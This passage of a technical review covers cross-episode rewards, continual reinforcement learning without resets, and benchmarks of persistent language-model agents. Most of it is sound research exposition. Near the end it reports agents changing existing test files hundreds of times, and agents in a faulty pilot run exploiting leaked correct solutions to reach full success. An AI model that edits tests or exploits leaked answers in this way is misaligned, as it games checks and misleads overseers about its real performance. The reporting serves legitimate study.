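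LaMer solved the most Minesweeper games within three attempts when it kept only its reflections (80.5%), compared with 74.4% when it kept both transcripts and reflections and 69.5% with only transcripts. On Sokoban, it solved about 56% with reflections, whether or not it also had transcripts, and 34.8% with only transcripts. A discount of 0.6 worked well on Sokoban and the web shop, while Minesweeper did better with 0.9.

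Both methods used the same number of attempts per training update, but LaMer took about twice as long because it couldn't run the attempts at one task in parallel. LaMer also did better on some new tasks. In a simulated household, it solved 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, a type of task not included in its training, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training.

Lin and colleagues trained models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, then tested whether the training transferred to new games: mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. Each lifetime had three episodes, and its reward was the number of successes. All the actions in a lifetime received the same credit, based on how that lifetime's reward compared with the average reward of four lifetimes on the same task. An action in the first episode could therefore get credit for a success in the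 third.

| Success in the third episode | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | 27% |
| Trained on single episodes | 45% | 21% |
| Trained on three-episode lifetimes | 55% | 59% |

Training on single episodes helped in the maze but slightly hurt in Mastermind, so better play in one game doesn't guarantee better use of past attempts. After a failed first attempt at a maze, the model trained on lifetimes visited 4.7 new positions in its second attempt, compared with 4.1 for the model trained on single episodes and 1.6 for the untrained model. The gap between the two trained models is small, so much of the advantage of training on lifetimes may come from better use of what the model found. A larger model trained on lifetimes matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the two test games.

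Other designs change the training reward or the agent's memory. *MAGE* (2026) trains language models over several episodes against the same opponent or task, but uses only the reward from the final episode. The agent therefore loses no reward by exploring in earlier episodes, which avoids the problem that Norman and Clune found. However, this reward would not suit the investment task, because it gives the agent a reason to cooperate only in the second-to-last episode.

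*Meta-TTL* (2026) separates the agent that acts from the one that remembers, much as Zheng and colleagues did. After each episode, a second model reads the history and rewrites the acting model's instructions. The acting model needs no memory of its own, but those instructions are the only information that reaches the next episode.

### Rewards for a cycle of actions

None of these studies tests a reward that depends on the agent repeating a cycle of actions across episodes. In most, the environment starts afresh each episode, so an earlier episode can help only by giving the agent information. In the others, the rewards change at random or on a schedule, regardless of what the agent does. The nearest case is an alternating bandit task in *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026), where language models sometimes kept choosing one arm even after the prompt had described the pattern.

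RL² could train on such a reward without any change, because it already treats the lifetime as one long episode. LaMer would need to continue after a success, since it would otherwise stop at the first reward and never learn to collect the next.

Even a three-episode lifetime would be long enough for a simple test. Suppose a machine has three buttons in a circle, and their order changes between lifetimes. Only two orders are possible, so pressing two different buttons reveals the current one. An agent that used earlier episodes would have a 50% chance of a reward in the second episode and would be certain of one in the third, for an average total of 1.5. A reset agent could average at most ⅔.

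## What does an agent need, and what does it risk, if it is never reset?

A meta-RL agent has many lifetimes, but an agent in *lifelong* (or *continual*) reinforcement learning has only one, and must learn while acting in an unbroken stream of experience. No boundary separates it from a reward seven episodes away, so it seems well placed to find cross-episode rewards. But it can't make repeated attempts from the same starting point or rely on a reset to get out of a bad state.

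### Learning within one life

Li points out that if an agent's goal is its total lifetime reward, its observations have to include the time, because the best action can depend on how much life is left. The agent therefore never observes the same thing twice. Suppose it uses Q-learning and updates the table entry for being at home at step 500. It will never be at step 500 again, so only a later agent that inherits the table can benefit from the update. Li compares the inherited table to an innate fear of heights, and the reward to the pain of a fall.

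The argument doesn't strictly apply to a neural network, which can use what it learned at step 500 when it reaches step 600. Li mentions this exception but considers it more a side effect than a desired property. The exception matters a great deal because most modern agents use neural networks. Even with this exception, an agent with one life can learn only from things that recur in some form.

Li therefore proposes *local* goals that recur. For example, a hungry person mainly wants food, and after eating may want a nap. Each goal expires when the agent achieves it or runs out of time, and another begins. In Li's experiment, an agent on a small grid had to fetch food and carry it home repeatedly for 100 million steps. It kept a pool of policies for each goal and gradually replaced the ones that scored badly. With some extra reward for distance travelled, it took about 25 million steps to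 learn to reach the food every time, or about 8 million if it favoured policies that take the same action in similar places. Each attempt lasted at most 24 steps, so even the faster learner needed hundreds of thousands of attempts at a simple task.

An agent with only local goals may still be able to earn cross-episode rewards, because a designer could use the goal to record whatever the agent needs to know about earlier episodes. Li's rule that an episode's score can depend only on that episode seems to exclude all three small tasks, but the current goal can depend on the agent's entire history. In the food experiment, the score also depends on the goal, since reaching the food counts only when the agent is supposed to be fetching it. The table shows what would happen if each press or choice were a separate local episode and the agent learned to maximise its score for each goal.

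| Task | What the goal records | What the agent learns | Average reward | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next button (three buttons) | The last press | Press the next button | 1 | 1 |
| Investment | The last action | Always defect | −½ | 0 |
| Code 2-1-3 (three buttons) | How much of the code is in | Press 3 after 2-1, otherwise press at random | 1/10 | 1/3 |

Local goals can thus supply memory but not credit. A designer could make each goal in the investment task last ten episodes, much like the blocks that Arora and colleagues use. Always cooperating would then score −1 or 0, depending on the action before the block, while always defecting would score −5 or −4. Longer goals wouldn't work for the code, because Li's agent must respond to the same observation in the same way until the goal expires, so it would press the same button three times.

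### When does learning never end?

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) calls a problem continual if the best agents never stop learning. The definition is relative to a chosen set of simple behaviours, the *basis*. Each behaviour might be, for example, one setting of a neural network's weights. An agent learns by switching between these behaviours as its experience grows, and it stops learning if it settles on one for good. The problem is continual if every optimal agent keeps switching forever.

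In one example, an environment switches at random among ten sets of rules, once every 1,000 steps on average, and the agent can't see which set applies. Q-learning with a constant step size earned more reward than a version whose step size shrank to zero, because the second version eventually stopped adapting.

Whether a task counts as continual under this definition depends on the basis, as the next-button task shows. If the basis contains only policies without memory, the best agent has to switch between "press 1", "press 2" and "press 3" forever, so the task is continual. If the basis also contains rules that depend on the last press, one fixed rule earns every reward and the task isn't continual. The agent presses the same buttons in both cases, but its behaviour counts as learning with the first basis and as memory with the second. The investment task isn't continual with either basis,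 because constant cooperation is optimal and needs no memory.

Abel and colleagues accept this dependence. They suspect any definition of continual learning needs some arbitrary point of reference, and argue that in practice computing power and memory limit which basis designers can choose.

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, want to replace more of the standard theory. They object to its assumption that environments follow a Markov decision process, its search for a fixed optimal policy, its use of expected total reward as the measure of success, and its episodic benchmarks. An agent in the real world can't return to an earlier moment and try again, so they propose to judge it by the situations it actually reaches. At each step t, they compare what the agent can expect over the next stretch of time with what it could expect if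 it changed its policy in some systematic way, such as by replacing it with a fixed one. The regret for that change is

(1/T) Σₜ [expected return after the change, given the history at t − expected return without it, given the same history].

An agent is *hindsight rational* if this regret approaches zero for every change in a chosen set. In the investment task, an agent that always defects will earn −5 over the next ten episodes, but would earn −1 if it switched to constant cooperation. The measure therefore favours cooperation if it covers the next ten episodes, as policy regret does, but favours defection if it covers only the next one.

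The measure differs sharply from policy regret in Arora and colleagues' trap, where a wrong first press removes all later rewards. No change of policy would help an agent already in the trap, so its average regret by this measure approaches zero. The measure can therefore track how well an agent adapts to its circumstances, but not how much reward it lost by getting into them. Bowling and Elelimy acknowledge that the measure can't rank two agents, because they may end up in different situations.

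An agent that never stops learning can still be short-sighted. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that agents should keep learning after deployment if they still receive a reward signal, and give Cursor Tab, which suggests code edits to programmers, as an example. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers use people's reactions to update the model every 1.5 to 2 hours. But training maximises the reward for a single suggestion, so the system is an episodic learner. By contrast, the ride-hailing company Lyft has to consider later rides, because each match between a driver and a rider moves the driver and changes which matches are possible next. Its system keeps updating its estimates of long-term value as rides take place, and according to Behdin and colleagues it brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue.

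### How far ahead should the agent look?

Even without resets, someone has to decide how much later rewards count. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives episodic tasks a limit on the number of steps and continuing tasks a discount factor γ instead. With no final step, the best policy in a fully observable environment no longer depends on the time, which removes Li's problem. But discounting can make an agent ignore cross-episode rewards almost as completely as an episode boundary does. The table shows how much of a payoff's value remains after discounting if each episode has 100 steps.

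| Discount factor per step | Payoff one episode later | Payoff seven episodes later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.09% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 93% |

In the investment task, cooperating is worthwhile only if the payoff keeps more than half its value after discounting. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would defect, even with perfect memory and no boundary between episodes, while one with 0.999 would cooperate.

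The alternative is to maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited run. A payoff then counts in full however late it comes, as long as the agent can keep collecting it. But a finite loss has no effect on this average. An agent that does badly for its first million episodes can have the same long-run average as one that does well from the start, so this objective gives the agent no reason to learn quickly.

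A discount factor γ close to 1 is a compromise, but it makes learning harder. If an agent earns an average of 1 per step, the value of every action includes a constant of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. If the investment task also paid 1 at every step, then with γ = 0.999 cooperation and defection would both have values near 1,000, and a neural network would have to learn that cooperation is worth about 0.4 more.

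*Reward Centering* (2024) removes the constant by subtracting the agent's average reward from every reward. In a continuing task, this doesn't change which policy is best. Centering helped substantially at common discount factors, and helped more as they approached 1. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, confirmed the benefit for a wider range of algorithms and larger tasks. Performance on the larger tasks still declined as the discount factor approached 1, but less sharply than without centering.

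Counting rewards beyond a reset can also change which behaviour is best. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, trained a simulated one-legged hopper with a standard algorithm and with a version that treats a reset as another step. The hopper earned 1 for every step on which it didn't fall, plus its forward speed, minus a penalty for effort. Under the standard algorithm, a fall ended the episode, and the agent counted no rewards after it. In the new version, the simulator stood the hopper up again and the rewards continued. The agent learned to dive forward, fall and repeat, which usually earned more per step than the standard agent.

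Farrahi and Mahmood replaced the constant reward with a penalty of 500 for each fall. The new version learned to hop as well as the standard one, although the simulator still stood the robot up after every fall. Designers can therefore let credit cross an episode boundary while still resetting the environment.

### Getting stuck

Giving up the environment's resets is harder. Some mistakes are permanent. A simulated hopper that falls, for example, can't stand up again without a reset. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues showed that agents can also fail even when recovery is possible. They trained agents to gather lettuce and carrots and make a salad. Agents trained in episodes solved 12% of the test problems, while agents trained in one unbroken run solved none. Without resets, agents often got stuck in corners or in areas without ingredients.

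The researchers then made the training world change more, for instance by making ingredients appear in random places more often. Success without resets rose from 0% to 70%, compared with 95% with resets, apparently on the same task. The tests always took place in the original, static world, so the agents hadn't just learned to solve an easier problem. A changing world partly replaces resets because it puts the agent in new situations even if the agent does nothing useful. But too much change made planning difficult, and a probability of change of 0.5 per step worked less well than 0.1.

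Making the task easier at first, for example by placing ingredients nearby, also helped. On all the tasks, this worked better than giving extra rewards for partial progress, which sometimes taught agents the wrong behaviour. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states wasn't enough to solve a harder task in which the agent had to collect materials from factory workers.

Wan and colleagues trained simulated robots without resets, then repeated the training with rare resets at random moments. They found two reasons why resets help. One appeared in a task where a humanoid robot had to stand up. Without resets, the robot spent long periods in nearly the same low position. Resets moved it to positions from which it could learn something new.

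In the other task, a snake-like robot had to swim forward. Random resets, at the most helpful of three rates, increased three algorithms' leads over random play by 370%, 465% and 1,384%. The angle of the robot's front segment had drifted to −50 radians, about eight full turns, so although the robot wasn't stuck, the network kept receiving numbers unlike any it had seen. Wrapping the angle to stay within one turn increased the same algorithms' leads by 1,608%, 347% and 1,027% without any resets.

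An agent that counts episodes could have the same problem. The count keeps growing, so the network always receives a new number, whereas the phase of a repeating pattern returns to earlier values.

Farrahi and Mahmood studied a robot arm that had to reach a series of targets. When they stopped resetting the arm every 50 steps, learning failed or became much slower in most of ten runs. The arm often stayed still or got stuck at the limit of its joint. They recovered the lost performance by making the agent act more randomly whenever its results stopped improving or got worse. This also worked on other simulated tasks and on a real robot.

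These experiments concern the position of a robot or the contents of a room, so they give no reason to wipe an agent's working memory between episodes or to stop counting later rewards.

### Recovering its bearings without a restart

An agent trying to discover a hidden rule also benefits from restarts, because they let it try different actions from the same state. Rivest and Schapire (1989), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, gave the first methods that provably work without restarts. A *homing sequence* is a series of actions whose results reveal which state the machine is in at the end.

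If the button gives a reward on every seventh episode, an agent that has lost count can work out where it is in the cycle by pressing the button in six consecutive episodes. There are seven possible results, one for each phase of the cycle. If the second press earns a reward, for example, the agent knows after the sixth that the next reward is three episodes away. If none of the six earns a reward, the next press will.

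Sandberg (2005), in *Homing and Synchronizing Sequences*, explains how to construct such a sequence for a machine whose rules are known:

1. Start by assuming that the machine could be in any state.
2. Find two possible current states that the results so far don't distinguish.
3. Add actions that would produce different results from those two states.
4. Repeat until the results always identify the current state.

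This works for any finite automaton without redundant states. If the automaton has n states, the sequence needs at most n(n − 1)/2 actions, or 21 for seven states, and some automata need that many.

*Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* (Ron and Rubinfeld, 1997) describes how the sequence replaces a restart. If an agent performs it twice and gets the same results, the machine must be in the same state afterwards both times. The agent can then try different actions from that state and compare what happens. An agent that doesn't know the machine's rules has to guess a sequence first and improve it whenever the same results turn out to lead to different states. Rivest and Schapire's method also needs a teacher, who gives the agent a counterexample when its model of the machine is wrong.

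Ron and Rubinfeld removed the teacher by having the agent act at random for long enough to visit every state. The time their method needs depends on the *cover time*, the number of random actions that gives at least an even chance of visiting every state from any starting point. In the next-button task with ten buttons, the cover time is fewer than 30 presses. In the code task, it grows exponentially with the length of the code. The agent also can't efficiently work out how long to keep trying, because a machine with a long code looks just like a machine that never gives a reward.

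Once the agent knows the automaton, it can find the best plan efficiently. Ron and Rubinfeld cite a 1989 result by Gilboa and Samet that, in games against an opponent whose strategy is a finite automaton, one optimal strategy is to lead the opponent round a cycle of states forever. The same reasoning applies to a machine that gives rewards, so an agent can get the best long-run average by repeating a cycle of actions. The best cycle has K presses in the next-button task and one action in the investment task.

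Homing sequences assume that the machine has no randomness. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2005) showed that an agent can approximately reset itself even when chance affects what happens and what it sees. The agent acts at random, without aiming for a particular state, until the probability of being in each hidden state hardly depends on where it started. In the next-button task, a single random press is enough, because every button is then equally likely to have been the last one pressed.

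Random presses alone can't reset the button on a seven-episode clock, because they don't affect the phase. Even-Dar and colleagues also randomise how long the reset lasts, so that it could end in any phase. They prove that in any environment where every state can be reached from every other, some procedure of this kind at least halves the influence of the starting state. Ten repetitions reduce that influence to less than a thousandth of what it was.

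Their agent uses these resets to divide its time into trials, resetting itself after each run of a strategy. It tests every strategy of a certain length, repeats the best one many times, and then moves on to longer strategies. The resets take up a shrinking share of its time, and its average reward approaches the best possible. But the method is extremely slow, and even a faster version takes time that grows exponentially with the number of steps the best strategy needs to get close to its long-run average. The guarantee also doesn't cover environments with traps, since an agent can't reset itself from a state it can't leave.

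### Forgetting and losing the ability to learn

An agent that keeps changing its weights can overwrite what it learned earlier. With a constant step size of 0.1, as in the experiment by Abel and colleagues, each update to a Q-value keeps 90% of the old value, so about 0.5% of the original is left after 50 updates. The learner adapts well when the rules change, but may have to relearn the old rules when they return. It never stops learning, as Abel and colleagues' definition requires, but it may not build up lasting knowledge.

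*Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) sets the more demanding goal of continuing to earn high rewards on every task the agent has seen so far. In its setting, the reward changes from task to task, but actions always have the same effects. The agent learns a model of those effects as it acts and uses the model to plan. The model therefore remains useful in the next task, whereas a policy trained for the old reward might not.

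Neural networks can also suffer *loss of plasticity*, becoming worse at learning anything new after long training. Behdin and colleagues, citing 2024 work on this problem by Dohare and colleagues, regard both forgetting and loss of plasticity as difficulties with the learner's network, not features that make a task continual. An earlier method by Dohare, Sutton and Mahmood, *continual backprop*, keeps adding randomness during training, whereas ordinary training relies on its initial random weights.

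An agent that has learned a fixed cross-episode pattern can avoid overwriting it by freezing its weights and using working memory to track where it is in the pattern. But if the rule changes in a way the frozen network can't handle, the agent has to start changing its weights again.

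## Do current language-model agents gain from structure that spans tasks?

A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that every call to the model starts from scratch, so its only information about the past is what is in its context window. An agent built on the model is a reset agent if each task begins with an empty window. It becomes a persistent agent if its *harness*, the program that runs the model and gives it tools, carries something over from one task to the next.

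The simplest thing to carry over is the whole conversation. When it gets too long for the context window, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, which is called *compaction*. Others keep a separate store of notes. *Rosetta Memory* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent reads stored entries relevant to what it currently sees, acts, and then adds an entry about what happened. Agents that work on a computer can also leave files behind, such as a script to rerun in a later task.

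All this gives an agent memory, but no reason to help later tasks. *Agents in the Large* (2026) points out that an agent can keep long-term memories and reuse its experience while still acting only for the current task's objective.

### Six series of related tasks

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested whether such agents improve with experience. They built six series of tasks, each with a hidden structure that a model can't know from its training but can work out along the way. Every system tackled each series in two ways, carrying its experience forward in one and starting every task afresh in the other. The difference in reward is the system's *gain*. To compare series, the researchers divide the gain by the room for improvement:

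normalised gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without).

The best system overall was also one of the simplest. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept the full conversation. The table shows its scores as percentages of the maximum for each series.

| Series | Tasks | Hidden structure | Starting afresh | With experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Channels in use, including silent ones | 22 | 41 |
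| Software repair | 19 | Layout and test commands of two codebases | 37 | 51 |
| Disease studies | 20 | Factors that predict survival | 18 | 24 |
| Database questions | 40 | Conventions of an unfamiliar database | 16 | 38 |
| Poker | 120 | Fixed strategies of three opponents | 28 | 30 |
| Sales forecasts | 12 | Growth rates by product and city | 43 | 83 |

Its normalised gain averaged 25.4%, but much of that came from the sales forecasts, where the gain was 71%. The gain averaged about 16% across the other five series.

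The database series shows how experience can help. The agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews without being told how the database is organised. The column names are obscure abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. Before each answer, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries. A correct answer earns 1 minus the fraction of those queries the agent used, and a wrong answer earns 0.

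Question 8, for example, asks how many verified purchases there are in the electronics data. An agent needs only one query if it has already learned that the table "g2_reviews" holds the electronics reviews and that the column "vrf" marks verified purchases. An agent that starts afresh would need two or three queries to rediscover these facts.

After question 20, the database gets a new price column for electronics products. The old column stays, so a query that uses it still runs but returns outdated prices. The agent has to notice that some of what it remembers is no longer true.

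Claude Code, a coding assistant, did best on this series. Running on Sonnet 4.6, it scored 22.1 out of 40 with experience and 8.2 without, a normalised gain of 44%.

Under this scoring, an extra query early on can also raise the total reward. An extra query on the first question loses the agent 1/15 of a reward, but if it reveals something that saves one query on each of ten later questions, the agent gains 10/15. An agent that considers only the current question would never run the extra query. The total scores don't show whether any agent ran extra queries to save later ones.

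### Is plain context better than a memory system?

Asawa and colleagues compared keeping the full conversation with using several systems that select what to keep. A notepad lets the model rewrite its own notes at every turn. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE updates a playbook after every task. In the table, a reward of 0 means doing as well as GPT-5.4 with no experience, and the cost is for one run of all six series.

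| Model and system | Reward (%) | Gain (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, full conversation | 22.3 | 25.4 | $30 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 19.0 | 23.9 | $39 |
| Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 3.5 | 18.2 | $32 |
| GPT-5.4, full conversation | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 6.6 | 14.6 | $27 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE | 4.6 | 8.6 | $63 |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 8.0 | 7.8 | $14 |

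The researchers conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory. It does on average reward, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0's gain was as large as the full conversation's. On the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, Mem0's gain is higher than the full conversation's (22.4% against 18.9%), though the averages there differ somewhat from the paper's. With GPT-5.4, some dedicated systems also earned more reward than the full conversation on particular series: Mem0 on databases, ACE on poker, and both on software repair. Keeping the full conversation is a strong and fairly cheap default, but not always the best choice.

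Notes have one advantage, which appears on the first task after each change in a series. On those tasks alone, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had kept the most useful knowledge. GPT-5.4 with a full conversation had kept almost none, and nearly all its gain came from adapting again after the change.

Experience can also mislead an agent. In the sales series, one agent decided it had forecast too many sales of a king-size bed in New York, so it predicted flat sales for the next five years. A year later it decided it had forecast too few and predicted growth of about 16% a year. It let the latest result override everything else it had seen. In poker, five of the 12 systems did worse with experience than without. Some of this may be luck, because each system played the series without experience only once.

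These models date from April 2026 or earlier, and in November the leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 20 text games with strange hidden rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Each agent played each game five or ten times, and in half of the games the characters or layout changed between attempts while the rules stayed the same. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61 out of 100, and its last few attempts averaged 23 points more than its first few. GPT-6 Astra averaged 56 and improved by 24 points, while the much weaker GPT-5 Mini averaged 22 and improved by 9.

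The researchers also held the model fixed and varied what it could carry from one attempt to the next.

| What carries over | Kimi K3, average | Kimi K3, improvement | Opus 5, average | Opus 5, improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Full record of earlier attempts | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Reflections on each attempt | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| General lessons | 40.1 | +8.3 | 45.3 | +12.3 |
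| Instructions and code that evolve | 48.0 | +1.8 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
| Workflows from successful attempts | 37.0 | +4.8 | 37.8 | +0.7 |
| Whatever the agent saves (OpenCode) | 50.2 | +17.1 | 53.8 | +21.3 |

With Kimi K3, the full record was at least as good as any of the methods that process it. With Opus 5, several methods were about equally good. Li and colleagues suggest that processing can turn a half-understood result into a firm rule, while a full record lets the agent recheck the evidence. In a game about combining ingredients, after a single failure, one agent added a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), which tests agents in social games with hidden rules, guards against this by keeping two separate memories, one in which the harness records what the agent experienced and one in which the agent writes its own conclusions.

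Both models did best with OpenCode, a coding harness that lets the agent decide when to look back at its records, run a calculation or check a plan. The agents in *Schema* (2026) go further by writing their understanding of an unknown environment as a program, which they test and revise. They discover hidden mechanisms about as well as people do.

### Ordinary tasks in one long session

The designers made sure that these benchmarks contained something to learn, but most users give an agent ordinary tasks, which it could solve one at a time. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) removed the reset between tasks in two standard benchmarks. In GAIA2, an assistant handles email, messages, calendars and contacts on a simulated phone. In SWE-Bench Pro, an agent fixes reported problems in real software. A session had up to 20 tasks on GAIA2 and up to 40 on SWE-Bench Pro.

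On both benchmarks, the conversation and the agent's own files carried over between tasks. On GAIA2, the state of the phone also carried over, including the effects of any mistakes. On SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers restored the software to the right version before each task. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, first with a reset before every task and then in one session.

| | GAIA2, searching | GAIA2, carrying out requests | SWE-Bench Pro |
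|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 87.6 → 86.2 | 83.2 → 80.2 | 51.0 → 50.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2 → 92.1 | 70.9 → 68.2 | 53.8 → 53.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3 → 76.0 | 70.1 → 63.8 | 50.4 → 44.3 |

None of the models became clearly more accurate. On average, Opus 4.6 lost 1.7 points, GPT-5.4 lost 0.3, and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9. They also became less consistent. GPT-5.4 solved 44.5% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks in all three of its runs with resets, but 36.9% in all three of its sessions.

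The agents gained speed, writing 20% to 60% less text per task. On GAIA2, the saving began with the second task, long before the context window was full. On SWE-Bench Pro, they opened about a quarter to a third fewer files because they already had information about the code from earlier tasks. The total cost may not fall as much, since the model has to process a longer history at every step. DeepSeek v4 Pro cut its effort most, which hurt its performance. It made broad edits early and changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times when it started each task afresh.

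On GAIA2, agents began writing small scripts to process their data and saved them in their home directory for later tasks. In one session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. Agents in later tasks reused the script and its assumption that there were no more than 130 contacts. Over 1,574 runs, agents whose scripts stopped at a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for those whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. The researchers didn't assign the scripts at random, so other differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

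A script like this does the same job as a chalk mark left for the next episode. It also carries a risk that the chalk mark didn't, because the agent can't tell from the script's output that some contacts are missing.

When Froger and colleagues raised the context limit on SWE-Bench Pro from 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) to a million, sessions kept nearly their whole history, but every model did worse. Compared with starting afresh, GPT-5.4 now lost 4.3 points, Opus 4.6 lost 7.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 15.1. With a 32,000-token limit on GAIA2, agents lost accuracy even on separate tasks, and two of the three models wrote more in sessions than on separate tasks because they had to regenerate what the summaries had left out. However, Opus 4.6 did better in a session on the search tasks, solving 88.4% compared with 82.8% separately.

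In one pilot run, a faulty setup left the software's later history, including the correct solutions, where agents could retrieve it. Agents that worked through the tasks in a session learned to do this from the early tasks and had a 100% success rate by the third. Agents that started each task afresh never did it, though they had the same access. The researchers excluded the run from their results, but it supports the idea that persistent agents can discover exploits that reset agents miss. However, each solution helped agents within its own task, so the exploit didn't involve a cross-episode reward.

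### Training inside a session

Froger and colleagues also trained an agent to work in long sessions. Their method, Seq-RL, has six steps.

1. Arrange training tasks into sequences in which the intended solution to one task never makes a later one impossible.
2. Let the untrained model work through the start of a sequence until its history exceeds about 100,000 tokens, then save the history and the state of the simulated phone. The model solves only about a quarter of these early tasks, so the history is full of mistakes.
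3. From that saved point, run eight separate continuations, each covering the next six tasks without a reset.
4. Score each task. Success counts for 85% of the score, and the rest depends on how well the agent's changes match a reference solution.
5. Combine each task's score with the scores of later tasks. If rᵢ is the score of task i, its training reward is Rᵢ = 0.85 rᵢ + 0.15 × (average score of the later tasks in the same continuation). The sixth task has no later tasks, so it simply keeps its own score.
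6. Subtract the average training reward of all the continuations from the same saved point, and adjust the weights so that what the agent wrote in tasks with above-average rewards becomes more likely.

Step 5 gives only a little credit across episodes. If the six tasks were six episodes of the investment task, Seq-RL would train an agent to defect. Even in the fifth episode, where the later average is just the sixth episode's reward, cooperating would change the training reward by 0.85 × (−½) + 0.15 × 1 = −0.275. Seq-RL would also discourage an extra database query that saved one query on every later question. But in the code task, early presses don't reduce the reward in their own episode, so even a small share of later rewards could train an agent to make them.

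The researchers trained Muse Glimmer-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 9,600 phone tasks and compared several versions of the training. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in sessions and, for SWE-Bench Pro, the change compared with solving the same tasks separately.

| Training | GAIA2, searching | GAIA2, requests | SWE-Bench Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 87.9 | 84.4 | 25.6 | −20.2 |
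| Separate tasks | 87.9 | 82.1 | 24.4 | −21.9 |
| Separate tasks, each after a long history | 92.1 | 85.1 | 41.3 | −6.3 |
| Six tasks in a row, no earlier history | 90.1 | 85.1 | 36.9 | −10.7 |
| Seq-RL | 92.5 | 86.3 | 42.0 | −6.0 |
| Seq-RL without credit for later tasks | 90.1 | 84.6 | 39.1 | not given |

Training on separate tasks left the SWE-Bench Pro gap at 21.9 points, while Seq-RL cut it to 6.0, although neither kind of training included software tasks. In long sessions, the untrained model almost stopped running tests and increasingly submitted no changes. After Seq-RL, the model ran tests in 2.7 turns per task instead of 1.1, but it still wrote about half as much as it did on separate tasks.

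Most of the improvement in accuracy came from practising with a long and messy history. A model trained this way on one task at a time, with no credit for later tasks, came within 0.4 to 1.2 points of Seq-RL. The main added benefit of the full method was that it wrote 21% to 41% less. Removing only the credit for later tasks lowered scores by 1.7 to 2.9 points, which is within the margin of error, and the researchers call this limited evidence. Seq-RL is therefore only weak evidence about the effect of credit across tasks, though it is good evidence that agents can learn to manage a long memory.

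*Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) assigns credit differently. It splits one long task into episodes, with earlier ones preparing for later ones, and gives them all the same final reward. Every episode, even the first, therefore gets full credit for a success in the last, whether or not it contributed. Imitating good examples raised the success rate from 20.4% to 41.6%, and reinforcement learning with shared credit added only 1.2 percentage points.

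### Patterns in the agent's own actions

An agent in these studies benefits from earlier tasks because it learned something or left something useful behind. For example, it knows where the tables are, how an opponent plays or which script to run. *VLRLA* (2026) gives a simple case, in which a robot has to put a power adapter on either a green or a yellow plate and only the reward reveals which is right. The robot's success rate rises after the first episode, once it has received a reward, but its earlier actions don't change which plate is right.

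In a cross-episode pattern like the one in the button tasks, the reward for one task depends on what the agent did in the previous one. The GAIA2 sessions come close to this by accident, because a mistake in one task can spoil a later one. But Froger and colleagues specified every task independently and arranged them so that correct solutions never interfere with each other. The poker opponents change in a sequence that brings two of them back, but the schedule is fixed and the agent can't influence it.

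The closest tests of such patterns keep them within a single episode. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, had small neural networks control hidden automata. In one task, a string of 0s and 1s builds up one symbol at a time. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. It earns a reward at the end if the number of 1s is even. Random play gets 67% of the best possible score. A simple reinforcement learning method did no better, at 66%, and the network's internal activity contained almost no information about whether the number of 1s was odd or even. A stronger method reached about 80%. The same kind of network learned to track the count perfectly when Allchin gave it the right answers during training, so the difficulty was in learning this from rewards alone.

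Allchin found a property that predicts which automata are hard to track. In a *permutation automaton*, no input leads from two different states to the same one, so an agent that loses track can't recover by choosing a particular action. The trained networks failed to track the state in 86 of 103 such automata. The button that gives a reward on every seventh episode and the machine that counts red presses both have this property. The next-button and code tasks don't, because some presses lead to the same state whatever came before. By this measure they should be easier, although Allchin warns that networks can fail on other automata too. A small trial with language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, which had to act without writing out their reasoning, showed similar differences between tasks.

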